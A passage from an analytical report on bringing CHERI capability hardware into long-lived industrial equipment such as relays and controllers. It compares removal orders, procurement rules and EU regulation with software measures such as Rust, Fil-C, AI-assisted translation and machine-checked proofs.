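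The public money is small. DSIT's tender notice valued the first stage at £800,000 before tax, while a UK government policy paper gave up to £1.5 million for the delivery partner. Larger sums go to suppliers. According to UKRI's *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers*, three chip companies will share almost £15 million, and five projects on tools and software will share another £6.1 million. That may be enough to help a start-up finish a microcontroller, but it won't pay for a new server processor.

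### Aiming for a date when owners will buy anyway

In the programme so far, Ravishankar has found that CHERI adoption moves fastest when a project is timed to coincide with a planned equipment refresh, a purchase or a new regulation. By then the owner has already accepted the cost of buying, installing and testing something new, so CHERI adds only the difference in cost between two new products.

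Projects can easily miss such dates. Britain's local electricity networks get their budgets from the energy regulator, Ofgem, in five-year periods, and the next one runs from April 2028 to March 2033. The Reclose2 project ends in March 2030, two years into that period. Network companies could still buy the upgraded device from their existing budgets, but a large rollout might have to wait until 2033. In that case, finishing the project two years late would probably delay the rollout little, but finishing four years late could delay it by most of another five-year period.

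This approach keeps owners from replacing old equipment with new equipment that lacks capability hardware, but it doesn't shorten anyone's replacement cycle. It matters most for equipment that owners buy in waves, such as smart meters. Ravishankar's evidence comes from projects that haven't delivered a product yet, so it shows what gets companies to make plans rather than to install equipment.

### Removing Huawei from British 5G networks

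Britain's removal of Huawei equipment shows how quickly a government can force replacement when money and substitutes are available. In July 2020 ministers told mobile operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove all of it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. They estimated that this decision, together with an earlier limit on Huawei's share, would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

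BT and Vodafone asked for more time, warning a parliamentary committee that removing Huawei's equipment within three years would cause widespread loss of service because engineers would have to switch off so many masts. The operators also had to replace Huawei's 4G equipment at many sites, since the first 5G networks relied on 4G equipment from the same maker.

Some interim deadlines slipped. The government first wanted Huawei out of the network core, which routes calls and data, by January 2023, but moved the date to the end of that year after consulting the industry. BT reportedly missed that date, with some older 2G and 3G services still running on Huawei equipment. The main deadline was still a year away at the end of 2026, and there seems to be no public count of how much equipment is left.

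Even if every operator meets the order's deadline, the gain is modest. With a ten-year service life, Huawei equipment bought in the last weeks of 2020 would have been gone by the end of 2030 anyway, so the order brings its removal forward by three years. Replacing Huawei equipment is also much easier than moving to CHERI would be, because Ericsson and Nokia already sold equipment that did the same job.

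Small American carriers had a harder time with a similar order. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to help them replace equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, but their approved costs came to about $5 billion. The regulator could therefore pay only about 40% of each claim, and many carriers delayed the work. Congress provided the remaining money in December 2024, more than four years after it created the scheme.

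### The American order on unsupported edge devices

CISA set much shorter deadlines in February 2026, when it ordered civilian federal agencies to remove edge devices that no longer receive security updates. Edge devices are the firewalls, routers and similar equipment that connect an organisation's network to the outside world. Agencies had three months to report which devices on CISA's list they owned. They have until February 2027 to remove those devices, and until August 2027 to remove any other unsupported ones they find.

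Neither removal deadline has passed, so nobody can yet tell how many agencies will comply. CISA doesn't seem to have published a total cost or a count of devices removed. The agencies pay from their own budgets, which could cause the same kind of delay the American carriers had.

Deadlines of 12 and 18 months are realistic here because agencies can buy a supported firewall today and install it without rebuilding the rest of the network. But the order requires only that equipment have vendor support, and the replacements will have ordinary processors. If agencies keep them for about six years, they will be due to buy again around 2033, a year after the earliest plausible date for protected telecoms equipment, so 2033 would be a good target for a CHERI firewall maker.

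### What similar orders would do for relays

A rule can cover new purchases or equipment already in use, and the effects are very different. Take the electricity company with 1,000 relays that each last 20 years. Suppose protected relays go on sale in 2032 and, without any rule, the company takes ten years to switch all its purchases to them.

Under a purchasing rule, the company may buy only protected relays starting in 2037. A removal order leaves its purchases unchanged until 2042, then gives it until 2050 to remove every unprotected relay.

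| Policy | Half protected | Nine tenths protected | All protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2047 | 2056 | 2062 |
| Purchasing rule from 2037 | 2046 | 2054 | 2057 |
| Removal order with a 2050 deadline | 2045 | 2049 | 2050 |

The purchasing rule does little to speed up protection for the first half of the relays because it leaves the old ones in place until their service life ends, which limits how much it can shorten the delay. The removal order protects the last relay 12 years sooner than having no rule. But the company has 750 unprotected relays in 2042, so it would have to replace about 94 a year instead of 50, and on average they would come out almost four years early.

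The deadline in a real order would probably slip, as the Huawei deadlines did. If the company finished three years late, it would still protect its last relay nine years sooner. The larger uncertainty is whether a regulator would impose such an order. Ministers acted against Huawei because they saw a threat from one foreign supplier. A regulator would find it harder to justify scrapping thousands of working relays just because they have ordinary processors.

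### What existing rules require

No current law or purchasing rule appears to require capability hardware. *Building a Safer Digital Future*, an article from the CHERI Alliance, treats a mandate for memory-safe processors as hypothetical, and the Alliance would have good reason to publicise a real one.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to changing what manufacturers build. It covers most products with software sold in the EU, though cars, medical devices and some others have their own rules. Since September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers must then design products to limit the damage an attack can do, and must handle security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter.

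The support period should be longer for long-lived equipment. UNE, Spain's standards body, summarises the duty as lasting as long as the product is expected to be in use. A relay maker might therefore have to provide fixes for 15 or 20 years, which would give it a financial reason to choose a processor that makes some flaws less urgent to fix. But it could also meet the Act's requirements with ordinary chips, safer programming languages and a good update system.

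The Act may work against CHERI in the short term. Makers are redesigning products now to meet the 2027 deadline, at least four years before protected controllers are likely to be on sale. Having paid for a redesign, they may sell the result for a decade. Most of the Act's duties also don't apply to products already on the market before the deadline, unless someone substantially modifies them. The Act exempts identical spare parts too. An operator can therefore keep replacing failed units with old models from its storeroom.

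Many companies aren't ready for the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). The Linux Foundation's *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (2026), based partly on a survey of 843 people, reports that awareness of the Act has stagnated. Some of the detailed standards are also late. ETSI's *Essential cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026) was still an interim draft in April, with publication planned for the second half of the year.

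ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, has also released a draft specification on memory safety itself, called TS 104 198. Eftimakis, in *A new ETSI standard could rewrite the memory-safety debate*, explains its five levels:

| Level | What a maker has to do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Follow basic development practices in an unsafe language such as C |
| 1 | Add code reviews, automated analysis and testing for memory errors |
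| 2 | Enforce memory safety in the main software, through a safe language, mathematical proof or hardware and software protection |
| 3 | Extend this to the libraries and other dependencies that it can control |
| 4 | Extend it to the whole system, including the kernel and other parts that everything else relies on |

A relay maker could reach level 2 by writing its main program in Rust, without changing its chip. CHERI becomes more attractive at level 4, where the maker would otherwise have to rewrite or verify an operating system and years of C code. Eftimakis, who works for the CHERI Alliance, considers it the most practical way to reach the top level. That is plausible for a product with millions of lines of C, but less so for a small new device whose developers could write nearly everything in Rust.

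The specification is voluntary, so its effect depends on who adopts it. The University of Cambridge calls this work a first critical step toward letting buyers and regulators state what they need. The Safety Critical Systems Club, a British professional group, compares the specification's levels to those in aviation and industrial safety standards. It thinks the specification's levels could help regulators introduce memory safety gradually. For example, a regulator could ask for level 2 in 2030 and level 4 in 2040.

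Government purchasing would be the easiest place to start. In 2024 DSIT's researchers advised it to recommend or require memory safety in the equipment departments buy, with guidance on which technologies qualify. A department could hardly demand CHERI by name, because British procurement law generally requires buyers to describe the performance they want and to accept equivalents. It could instead ask for level 4 on ETSI's scale and let CHERI suppliers compete with everyone else.

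Rules for infrastructure operators are looser still. According to a UK government consultation on load control, Britain's network-security regulations don't prescribe specific measures. The government plans to extend them to companies that remotely control 300 megawatts or more of electricity demand, equivalent to about 100,000 homes each running a 3-kilowatt appliance. These companies would have to manage their cyber risk, but could do so without buying CHERI controllers.

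### Replacing only the processor

Many industrial controllers are modular. A metal rack holds a processor module, a power supply, communication modules, and the input and output modules that connect to sensors and valves. Most of the wiring runs to the input and output modules, so engineers can replace the processor module without disturbing that wiring.

Swapping a single module could cut the cost of a shutdown considerably. In the earlier example, a factory lost $400,000 of production during an eight-hour replacement. If the swap took two hours, it would lose $100,000. The new module would have to fit the old rack and work with the other modules in it, so in practice only the original manufacturer could supply it. The operator would also still have to test the control program on the new processor.

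Suppose operators replaced the processor module halfway through a controller's 15-year life, and all new modules sold were protected by ten years after the first protected one went on sale. Under the replacement model, half of the processors would be protected after about 9 years instead of 12.5, and 90% after about 14 years instead of 19.5.

However, the other modules often have their own processors. In July 2023 Rockwell Automation, a large American maker of controllers, disclosed a flaw in several communication modules for its ControlLogix range. An attacker could send a malformed message that made the module write outside a buffer, and could then run code on it. A CHERI processor module in the same rack would not have prevented this. Replacing the communication module first would make more sense, since it receives messages from the network.

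Military aircraft have been upgraded this way for longer. In the 1990s, several European air forces began replacing three older computers in their F-16 fighters with a single modular one. If an air force keeps an aircraft for 40 years and replaces its main computers once, halfway through, an aircraft delivered in 2030 could get capability hardware in 2050 instead of never. Its radar, engine controls and weapons might still contain dozens of unprotected processors, and so might the equipment that mechanics plug into it.

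Changing the computer can also cause delays. The American military stopped accepting new F-35 fighters for a year from July 2023 because the software for their upgraded computers wasn't ready. A CHERI upgrade would change the compiler and the pointer format as well, so it could easily be delayed too.

### Starting at the boundary

Another option is to put the first protected devices where outside messages enter a network. As the earlier example of gateways and relays showed, this can cover most attack routes while most of the equipment remains unprotected. Boundary devices are also frequent targets. In slides for a March 2026 talk, Whitehouse pointed to serious flaws found the year before in Citrix, Ivanti and WatchGuard products that companies use to control access to their networks. The WatchGuard flaw was an out-of-bounds write, the kind of error CHERI is best at stopping.

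How much a protected gateway helps the devices behind it depends on what it does with messages. Suppose an attacker can trigger a flaw in a relay by sending a message whose stated length is wrong. If the gateway only forwards messages, the bad one reaches the relay whether or not the gateway has CHERI. If the gateway decodes each message, checks it and writes a new one, it will reject the bad length. The obvious target is then the decoding code, which CHERI protects.

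The relays would still be exposed to anything that bypasses the gateway, such as an infected maintenance laptop or a forgotten modem.

A maker can also add a small protected chip beside an ordinary processor. lowRISC plans to support CHERI in the next version of OpenTitan, its open-source security chip, according to the CHERI Alliance. Chips of this kind store secret keys and check that a device starts with genuine software. CHERI would make the keys harder to steal. Adding such a chip might be the fastest way to get capability hardware into servers, but it would leave nearly all of their software unprotected, so an attacker could still exploit a buffer overrun in a program on the main processor.

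### The case against hurrying

Ordering the removal of old equipment too early could delay protection. If a regulator made the electricity company replace all its relays in 2031, a year before protected ones could go on sale, every new relay would have an ordinary processor and would stay in service until 2051. On its normal schedule, the company would have protected 70% of its relays by then.

The most immediate limit is the supply of chips. *CHERI Adoption Programme* (Finney, 2026) lists the main obstacles from the CHERI Alliance's interim study of adoption, and puts the lack of chips first, including chips that can run Linux. A deadline set now would give a few young companies more orders than they could fill, and customers would have few alternatives if one of them failed or raised its prices.

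The first chips may have faults. A maker can work around some processor faults in software, but a serious one in the capability checks could force owners to replace every unit they had just paid to install. A few years of use in less critical equipment would reveal many of these problems. The CHERI Alliance also lists skills shortages and certification gaps as barriers to adoption, and a deadline would leave companies competing for the same few engineers and assessors.

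Replacing relays carries its own risk of power cuts. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, regularly finds that incorrect settings are among the leading causes of relays operating when they shouldn't or failing to operate when they should. If engineers replaced nearly twice as many relays a year, they would have nearly twice as many chances to get a setting wrong, and probably less time to check each one.

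If replacing a relay costs $20,000 including labour, the removal order in the table would add about $7 million to the company's spending between 2042 and 2050, because the company would replace 350 more relays in those years than it otherwise would. A tenth of that money could instead pay for a $14,000 upgrade to each of its 50 gateways.

Software may also improve faster than owners can replace hardware. In *Memory Safety at Scale*, a talk about Google's experience, Rebert (2026) suggested that the software industry might finish its move to memory safety in 2060, then asked whether AI could bring that forward to 2035. Rebert put question marks on both dates and identified temporal safety as a remaining gap. If 2035 is roughly right, it would be hard to justify forcing owners to replace working relays in the 2040s wherever they can install better software.

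These objections apply mainly to forced removal. A government that wants to move sooner could promise to buy a fixed number of protected controllers at an agreed price if they pass its tests by a certain date. Chipmakers would have a customer to plan for, no operator would have to scrap working equipment, and the government would pay nothing if the chips failed the tests.

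## What protects equipment in the meantime, and does it make capability hardware unnecessary?

Software measures could protect most equipment that still gets updates, and could do so years before CHERI. Some of them have almost no effect on speed. They do little for devices that nobody updates. CHERI would still be useful in new equipment for code that nobody rewrites, but software may have removed much of the problem by the time most controllers have CHERI.

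The times in the table are estimates. The CHERI row is there for comparison.

| Measure | Time to reach equipment that gets updates | Cost in speed and memory | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds checks in the C++ library | 1–2 years | About 0.3% slower | C code, and C++ code that uses plain pointers |
| Fil-C, a compiler that adds checks to C and C++ | 1–3 years | Up to about 4 times slower, with several times the memory | Kernels, small controllers, programs without source code |
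| Rust for new code | 5–10 years | Usually small | Old code that stays in use |
| AI translation of C into Rust | By about 2035 if AI greatly speeds up the work | Usually small | Programs without source code |
| AI-written patches | Days to write, months or years to install | Usually none | Flaws that nobody has found |
| Machine-checked proofs | Weeks for a library, probably years for a product | None | Anything outside the proof's assumptions |
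| Network isolation | Months | None on the device, but some delay to messages | Devices that have to accept outside messages |
| CHERI | New equipment only, with first volume sales between 2028 and 2040 | Often a few percent slower, with up to 20% more memory | Equipment already in use |

### Bounds checks in the C++ library

C++ programs often keep data in library types such as `std::vector`, an array that stores its own length. The ordinary library doesn't normally check an index against that length before using it. A hardened library does, so a program that tries to access an element past the end of the array stops instead of accessing the memory next to it. Developers turn the checks on when they build the program, and most of their code stays the same.

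Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes how the company added bounds checks to its C++ code. Google turned on the checks in its tests, gave developers time to fix the bugs this exposed, and then extended the checks to its production servers over several months. The process took more than a year. The checks uncovered over 1,000 bugs, and crashes from invalid memory accesses fell by 30%. Google's services ran 0.30% slower on average, so a company with 1,000 busy servers would need about three more.

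Other companies can do the same with the libraries they already have. *C++26* (2026) explains that the three main C++ libraries each have their own hardened mode, and that the new language standard replaces these modes with a common one.

But the bounds checks don't cover plain pointers or provide temporal safety. Google found that 40% of the memory-safety flaws that attackers exploited over about a decade were spatial, so even perfect bounds checks would have missed many of the rest. Google's *Secure by Design* argues that there is "no realistic path" to making C++ rigorously memory-safe.

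A C++ library doesn't help a relay maker whose software is written in C. Apple has developed a C extension in which programmers mark a pointer with the variable that holds its length, and the compiler adds bounds checks. Adding the marks makes this more work than using a C++ library.

### Fil-C

Fil-C makes C and C++ programs memory-safe on an ordinary processor. It is largely the work of one programmer, Filip Pizlo, and resembles CHERI in software. Alden (2025), in *Fil-C*, describes how it works:

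1. When a program requests a block of memory, Fil-C records the block's upper bound just in front of it.
2. When the program stores a pointer in the block, Fil-C puts the address in the usual place. It puts the record of what the pointer may access in a second, hidden block.
3. Before each access, the compiled code checks the address against the bounds and stops the program if it is outside them.
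4. When the program frees the block, Fil-C marks it as free, so any later access stops the program. A garbage collector makes the memory available again only when no pointers to it remain.

With Fil-C, pointers still look 8 bytes long to the program, but the compiled code can't link with code from other compilers. A manufacturer therefore has to recompile every library, as it would for CHERI, but doesn't have to wait for a chip.

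Most of the software seems to work well with Fil-C. In *Notes by djb on using Fil-C* (2025), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein reports that OpenSSL, OpenSSH, SQLite and dozens of other packages ran without problems, though some needed patches from Pizlo first. In his nearly 9,000 small benchmarks of cryptographic software, programs compiled with Fil-C typically took one to four times as many processor cycles as with an ordinary compiler. Rebert cites an estimate that Fil-C programs use three to six times as much memory.

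The substation gateway described earlier could probably keep up while running software compiled with Fil-C. If its processor is busy 20% of the time, a fourfold slowdown raises that to 80%. A small relay controller that uses 100 of its 256 kilobytes of memory would need 300 to 600 kilobytes with Fil-C, so the program wouldn't fit. Fil-C also can't compile the Linux kernel, so the gateway's kernel would be as exposed as before.

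CHERI does similar checks with much less overhead. According to Chisnall, in *Adopting Memory-Safety and Fine-Grained Compartmentalisation with CHERI*, pointers take up from less than 1% of memory to 10% or 20% on a desktop, and CHERI doubles the memory they use. Chisnall, who co-founded SCI, thinks the checks add almost no overhead because the processor does them in parallel with other work. But *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) measured a significant slowdown on Morello for pointer-heavy data that fits in the processor's cache, because the cache holds only half as many of the larger pointers. Schmitz, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *TechReport*, still describe CHERI's effect on performance as "understudied".

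### Rust for new code

Android has the best results from writing new code in Rust. Google (2025) found about a thousand times fewer memory-safety flaws per line in Android's Rust code than in its C and C++. Android's yearly number of memory-safety flaws fell from 85 in 2022 to below 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Developers also had to undo Rust changes only a quarter as often and spent 25% less time reviewing them.

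Rust programs can still contain memory-safety flaws because programmers can switch off some of the compiler's checks in blocks marked `unsafe`. Vander Stoep describes one such flaw that Android's developers caught in Rust code in 2025, shortly before it would have reached users.

Rust's own bounds checks take some time, but compilers can often remove them. *Cross-Layer Characterization and AI-Assisted Diagnosis of C-to-Rust Performance* (2026) presents one way to do this. If a loop reads the first 100 items of an array, the improved compiler has the program check once that the array holds at least 100 items, then run a copy of the loop with no further checks.

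This approach works well for Android because its developers write a lot of new code each year. A controller maker may change very little of its code. If it replaced 5% of its remaining C code with Rust each year, about 60% of the original C would still be there after ten years.

### AI translation of old code

Chisnall estimates that rewriting the roughly 100 million lines of old code behind a CHERI desktop would cost at least tens of billions of dollars, or hundreds of dollars a line. SCI benefits if rewriting looks expensive, but the estimate is plausible if human programmers do the work.

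AI could make translating C into Rust far cheaper. Translation is difficult because C code leaves out information that Rust needs. If a C function receives a pointer to some text, the pointer doesn't show how long the text is, which part of the program should free it, or whether another part might change it while the function is using it. Older translation tools avoid the problem by producing `unsafe` Rust that keeps the C pointers and many of their bugs. An AI model can instead work out the missing information by reading the code that calls the function. It can then run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results.

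In 2024, DARPA started a programme called TRACTOR to translate C into Rust automatically. Google is also changing its C++ code to check the bounds of every access, and suggests this could make an eventual automated translation easier.

But a translated relay program is a new program, so the maker has to test it and usually certify it again. Even after the maker delivers it, the relays' owners may never install it. A relay might also depend on a quirk in the old code that no test covers. Translation therefore seems likely to reach cloud services and phones several years before it reaches much industrial equipment.

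### AI-written patches

AI can already write some fixes quickly. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny of Anthropic used a model to analyse one of the company's programs and got 16 fixes from a couple of short prompts.

For much equipment, writing the fix is only a small part of the delay. If a relay maker takes three months to write a fix and the owner takes another two years on average to install it, the flaw stays open for 27 months. Writing the fix instantly would cut that to 24. People also have to review fixes before anyone can install them, as the backlog of AI-reported flaws shows.

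AI might help more with devices whose source code is lost. DARPA has funded research on making small repairs directly to old binaries, and an AI model can read machine code well enough to suggest where to make them. The operator would still need a way to load the changed program onto the device.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

A proof can rule out a flaw without adding checks to the running program. If a proof shows that no message can crash a relay's message decoder, a malformed message won't stop the relay. With CHERI or Fil-C, the same message might crash a faulty decoder, but an attacker couldn't use it to take over the decoder.

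Proofs of this kind used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source code with huge numbers of generated inputs. These tests can find crashes, but they can't rule out crashes on untested inputs.

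Claude proved that, for 239 of these tests, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A separate program checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks, and Claude patched some bugs along the way. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), an average of about 750,000 per test.

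Each of the proofs for the 123 libraries covers only the functions that a particular test calls, so it doesn't protect a relay maker that uses other functions in the same library. The proofs also assume a RISC-V program that does one thing at a time and contains its own copy of every library it uses. They apply to compiled code, so a maker that recompiles a library for a different processor needs a new proof.

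Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows how much harder x86 is to verify. On the processor in Leip's tests, the standard C library's routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions, while a simpler library's routine on RISC-V has 14. Leip's team began in mid-September 2026 and had a proof covering the full run of one x86 program by the end of October. The proof assumes one specific processor model and a single-threaded program.

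Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove. A proof that a relay never writes outside its memory doesn't show that it will cut the power at the right current. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* also warns that developers may not adopt the proven version of a library.

Even so, a few weeks for 123 libraries is fast. Makers could plausibly have proofs for the most exposed parts of new industrial products, such as message decoders, by about 2030, before protected controllers go on sale.

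### Network isolation

Isolation keeps hostile messages away from a device, so it can protect equipment that nobody can update. An operator can usually set it up in months without the manufacturer's help. The options range from a firewall that lets through only a few kinds of message to a data diode, a link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction.

A data diode lets a substation send readings to the control room but blocks commands coming back, so an engineer has to drive to the substation to change a setting. Chisnall similarly says that isolating any two computer systems is easy, because you can run them on separate machines, but it gets hard when they need to share data.

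Relays in a substation also send each other messages that must arrive within a few milliseconds, which leaves little time to inspect them. Malware can still reach a separate network. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, could spread on USB drives to computers with no internet connection.

### Rebert's 2060 and 2035

Rebert, who works on memory safety at Google and co-wrote *Hardening the C++ Standard Library at massive scale* (Dionne, Rebert and colleagues, 2025), described a software-only route to memory safety in a March 2026 talk. Three trends are advancing it: people gradually find and fix flaws in old code, bounds checks now add little overhead, and AI can translate code into safer languages. Rebert suggested the work might take until 2060, or until 2035 if AI made software development 10 to 100 times faster.

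The 2035 date allows for a lot of work that AI can't speed up. Without a speed-up, the work would take 34 years, from 2026 to 2060. If AI made all of it ten times faster, it would take less than four years and finish around 2029. Finishing in 2035 leaves time for about a fifth of the work to continue at its old pace, which would take about six years. If AI made the rest a hundred times faster, the slow part could take nearly nine years. Review, testing and gradual rollout could easily take that long.

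In one of the two scenarios Rebert described for CHERI, AI progress levels off and nobody can rewrite most open-source software. Companies like Google harden their own code but still depend on a huge amount of other people's C and C++, especially in operating systems and language runtimes. CHERI would then be valuable because it gives spatial safety to code that a company doesn't own and can't change. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) describes this compatibility with old code as CHERI's most significant advantage over Rust.

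Temporal safety would still be a problem in that scenario. Rebert thinks the current hardware methods have too much overhead and may need a breakthrough. *CHERI-D* (2026) tries to address this with a design that gives each object its own identifier, which it tests on an FPGA prototype.

Rebert calls the other scenario "The Great Rewrite". AI translates most C and C++ into safer languages, and CHERI keeps three narrower uses:

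- **Just-in-time compilers.** If developers rewrote a browser's JavaScript engine in Rust, the Rust compiler would check the engine but never see the machine code it generates. An error in the engine could still produce code that reads outside an array.
- **Operating systems and firmware.** Low-level software gives addresses to network cards and other hardware, and a programming language can't enforce its rules there. CHERI helps with only part of this, because it checks the processor's own accesses and doesn't automatically check what a network card writes to memory.
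- **Mixed programs.** A Rust program may still call a C library, and a bug in the library can overwrite the Rust program's data. With CHERI, the program can give the library access only to the data it needs.

AI progress hasn't levelled off, and the 123-library proofs suggest that AI can do large amounts of careful work on old C code. So the Great Rewrite looks more likely than it did when Rebert gave the talk, although open-source maintainers would still have to accept the new code.

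### Is Watson's 30 years out of date?

Robert Watson, who helped create CHERI, was much more pessimistic about rewriting. *CHERITech'24* (Watson, Moore and Fuchs, 2024), slides for a conference that April, describes a complete rewrite as "nearly infinitely expensive" and concludes that it won't happen for at least 30 years, which would be 2054 at the earliest. It also describes many uses of Rust as "token".

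The argument that translating existing code costs too much is weaker than it was. If AI cut the price from $300 a line to $3, translating Chisnall's 100 million lines would cost $300 million instead of $30 billion. These prices are illustrative, but a large company could afford $300 million. Android's results also show that Rust can have more than a token effect, at least where one company controls most of the code.

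Watson's estimate of 30 years may still be about right for equipment in the field. If every new relay had memory-safe software from 2035, nobody updated the old ones, and each relay lasted 20 years, the last unsafe relay would go out of service in 2055, a year after the 30 years end. AI has probably made the estimate too long for writing the software, but it has done much less to speed up replacing the machines.

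Watson's claim would hold for longer if read literally, because some C code will probably survive wherever nobody sees a reason to replace it. Whether attackers can reach that code matters more for security.

### Is late hardware pointless?

Supporters of CHERI give several reasons to deploy it even if most software is safe by 2035 and CHERI would not protect half of all controllers until 2045 or later. Some of these reasons are better than others.

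One argument for capability hardware is that industrial equipment lasts a long time, but this applies only to equipment that owners buy after models with CHERI go on sale. A relay that a company specifies in 2027 and installs in 2030 could run until 2050, but it will have an ordinary processor, so CHERI can't help it. A relay from 2034 with a CHERI processor might run until 2054 with its original software, and the processor would still block many of the flaws found in that software.

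Unlike patching, CHERI can stop attacks on flaws nobody knows about. Google (2025) estimates in a set of slides that memory-safety flaws make up 75% of those used in zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before the vendor has a fix. These attacks are a good reason not to rely on patching alone. But Rust, Fil-C and hardened libraries also protect against many unknown flaws, and they don't need a new chip.

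The case for capability hardware is stronger for code that will stay unsafe, such as the firmware and language runtimes on Rebert's list. CHERI can also limit the damage when an attacker takes over part of a program. Rewriting the program in Rust doesn't do this by itself, and it wouldn't stop a malicious library that a developer had included by mistake. Chisnall estimates that dividing a program into protected compartments usually takes 1% to 3% more code.

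CHERI's benefit will still shrink as software improves. Memory-safety flaws already make up less than 20% of all flaws on Android, so if CHERI stopped two-thirds of them, it would block at most about 13% of the total. At a company where memory-safety flaws still made up half of all flaws, it would block about a third.

Money spent on chips might therefore do more good elsewhere. At the start of November 2026, open-source projects had not yet fixed 4,458 flaws that Anthropic had reported. If each took an engineer two days at £500 a day, fixing them all would cost about £4.5 million. That is less than a third of the nearly £15 million that Britain is giving to three CHERI chip companies.

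The comparison somewhat overstates the benefits of repair. Those fixes would deal with one batch of flaws, but more flaws would follow, and many of the fixes would never reach old controllers. A good chip design could protect several generations of equipment. For phones and cloud servers, which get updates within weeks, the next million pounds would probably do more good spent on repair and rewriting. The case for CHERI is stronger for controllers and relays, because each new unit may have to last 20 years with few updates.

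Buyers can also order equipment with spare capacity for software protection. An electricity company that orders relays before protected ones exist could ask for twice the memory and processor speed it needs today. The maker would then have more room to add software checks later, if the company is willing to install the update.

### Equipment that neither route reaches

Some equipment with an ordinary processor will never get better software because the maker no longer supports it, it has no way to install updates, or the operator can't afford the shutdown or the new certification.

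If the company with 1,000 relays can buy protected ones from 2032, and they take ten years to account for all its purchases, it will have 160 protected relays and 840 ordinary ones in 2040. If three in ten of the ordinary relays no longer get updates, 252 relays will have neither protected hardware nor updates. The real number could be much higher or lower, because few operators know how many of their devices no longer get updates.

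| Equipment | Why neither route reaches it | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Old protective relays and controllers | No updates, and the owner keeps them for decades | Isolation, then replacement at a planned shutdown |
| Remote pumping-station units | Few updates, and engineers rarely visit | A protected gateway in front of the unit |
| Old home routers and firewalls | Support has ended, and they have to face the internet | Removal |
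| Unsupported infusion pumps and scanners | Certification discourages changes | A separate hospital network, or removal |
| Old cars with mobile connections | Support ends long before the car is scrapped | Disconnecting the mobile link |
| Cheap connected appliances | The maker has stopped supporting them | Disconnection or removal |

Isolation suits devices that need few messages from outside. A relay can keep protecting its power line with no connection to the control room, although its owner will lose remote readings and control. A home router can't work without accepting internet traffic, so once its maker stops fixing it, the owner has to replace it. Many owners don't know that support has ended, and internet providers may be the only companies able to tell them.
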